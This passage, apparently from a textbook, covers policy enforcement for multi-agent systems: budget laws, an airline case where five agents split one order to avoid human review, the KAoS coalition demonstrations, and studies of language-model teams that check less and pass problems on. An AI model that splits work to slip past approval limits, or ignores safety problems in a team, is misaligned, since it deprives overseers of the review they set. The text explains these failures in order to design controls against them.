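| Message | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The regulator gives a client v units | Add v to the client's budget |
| A client moves v units to another client | If v is between zero and the sender's budget, subtract v from the sender and add it to the recipient |
| A client sends a query | If the sender's budget is above zero, subtract 1 and forward the query |

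If the regulator gives a manager 100 units, and the manager passes 60 to one client and 40 to another, the clients can send at most 100 queries between them, and no controller has to track the total. Without the lower limit on v, a client could "move" −50 units to a rival, raising its own budget by 50 and cutting the rival's by the same amount.

The law can also impose duties. In an extended version, a client that sends no query for ten seconds must return its budget to the regulator. The controller starts a timer when budget arrives, restarts it after each query, and returns the budget if the time runs out. Minsky and Ungureanu call this a sanction, although the controller is carrying out the duty for the agent. Even this short law has an odd consequence. If a client receives 50 units, receives another 50 nine seconds later, and sends no query, it loses all 100 after one more second because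 the first timer clears the whole budget.

Joining the group is voluntary, but the database can refuse queries that are not governed by the law, so clients have to join to use it. The basic design guards against bugs and ignorance of the law. To resist deliberate attacks, it also needs certified controllers and digitally signed messages. The design governs only messages that pass through controllers, so two agents could still coordinate through a shared file.

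### Five obedient agents and one order

A group of agents can defeat the purpose of a rule even when each agent obeys it. Suppose the airline lets each purchasing agent spend up to 1,000 euros a day without approval, because the finance manager wants a person to review anything larger. A coordinating agent needs 50 headsets at 100 euros each. It divides the order among five purchasing agents, and each buys ten, so no person reviews the 5,000-euro order.

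Each checker allows its 1,000-euro purchase because it is within the 1,000-euro limit. The airline has spent 5,000 euros on one order, and nobody has reviewed it. This can happen without the coordinator intending to evade the rule, since its job is to divide up work. More generally, a 2025 report by the Gradient Institute states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Under the airline's rule, anyone who can start another agent can also raise the total limit by 1,000 euros a day.

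One remedy is shared state. All the checkers use a single running total S for the order, and allow a purchase of x euros only if

S + x ≤ 1,000

They then add x to S. The first agent's purchase goes through, and the other four need approval. As with the double purchase that Zhou and Zhang describe, the check and the addition have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, all five agents could read a total of zero at the same moment.

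The checkers also need a reliable way to tell that the five purchases belong together. If each agent chooses its own order number, the checkers will keep five separate totals. The finance system should therefore issue one order number when a person makes the original request. The total should also not reset overnight, or a single agent could buy ten headsets a day for five days.

The airline could instead delegate limits. The coordinator receives 1,000 euros for the whole task and can pass on only money that it still holds. If B₀ is the coordinator's remaining budget, B₁ to B₅ are the purchasing agents' budgets, and X is the amount spent so far, then

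B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅ + X = 1,000

Passing on money moves it from one agent's budget B to another's, and a purchase moves it from a B to X, the total spent. The sum of all budgets and X therefore stays at 1,000 euros. Since no budget can fall below zero, X can never exceed 1,000. A sixth agent would start with nothing and leave the sum unchanged. Minsky and Ungureanu's database law applies the same rule to queries instead of euros.

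| Design | Result when five agents each request 1,000 euros | What each check needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per agent | All five purchases go through | The agent's own total for the day | The overall limit grows with the number of agents |
| Shared total per order | One goes through | A common record and a reliable order number | Checks depend on reaching the common record |
| Delegated budget, 200 euros each | None goes through | The agent's own remaining budget | Money may sit with an agent that does not need it |

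With delegated budgets, an agent that needs 300 euros can't spend more than its 200, even if the other agents don't need theirs. A rule that returns unused budgets, like the ten-second rule for the database, reduces the problem. Under either remedy, the coordinator should ask for approval of the full 5,000 euros before any agent buys anything, because otherwise the airline may end up with ten headsets when it needs 50.

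Budgets work only for things that checkers can count. If one agent reads a confidential price list and another writes to a competitor, the checker has to determine whether information passed between them, which requires a record of where information came from across both agents.

### KAoS in two military programmes

Bradshaw's group used KAoS in two programmes under DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes one of them, known as CoAX. CoAX was a series of staged demonstrations set in a fictional African conflict, in which the United States, Britain and an invented country called Gao belong to a peacekeeping coalition. KAoS grouped the coalition's agents into domains by country, headquarters and function, with policies for each.

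In the story, Gao's partners distrust it, and the coalition has placed one of its agents in Aroma, a virtual machine that limits resource use. Gao feeds its partners false information, and the agent then launches a denial-of-service attack, using so much of a computer's capacity that other agents slow down. When the agent exceeds its limits, a KAoS guard automatically triggers a policy change, and Aroma cuts the agent's allowance. An operator can then reduce it further by hand. The defence does not depend on Gao's cooperation or on understanding the agent's purpose.

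CoAX also connected US and British military planning systems that had previously worked separately. It is good evidence that one set of policies can govern agents from several organisations, but weaker evidence of security, because the attack was scripted and Allsopp and colleagues give no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

In the other programme, Ultra*Log, Bradshaw and colleagues worked with the company Network Associates to extend KAoS and apply it to logistics software. They aimed to keep the software working during cyberattacks and when networks or computers were overloaded or compromised.

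Groups whose membership and rules keep changing also need a system that can process new policies quickly. In limited tests on an ordinary computer of the time, Bradshaw and colleagues found that resolving conflicts took a fraction of a second, while loading each new policy into the theorem prover usually took about ten times as long. They then changed the system so that it no longer had to load every policy into the prover.

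### Teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents can also behave worse than their members would alone, even when nobody has split up a budget. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 business consulting and software development tasks. All the agents used aligned models, which are trained to act as people intend. The teams' solutions served the business goals better than a single agent's but were less aligned. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed the difference.

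Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause in consulting and software tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead and having the coordinator publish a safety specification for the team did.

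The result for the safety lead fits the definition of a policy as a constraint on a particular subject. If the rule is "The team must check customer data before release", each agent can assume that another has done the check. Naming the safety lead instead of the team makes one agent responsible. Both measures still rely on the agents' own reasoning, and neither blocks an action. An airline could add enforcement by holding every release until the safety lead has approved it. The enforcement point could then guarantee that an approval was on record, but not that the lead had examined the data.
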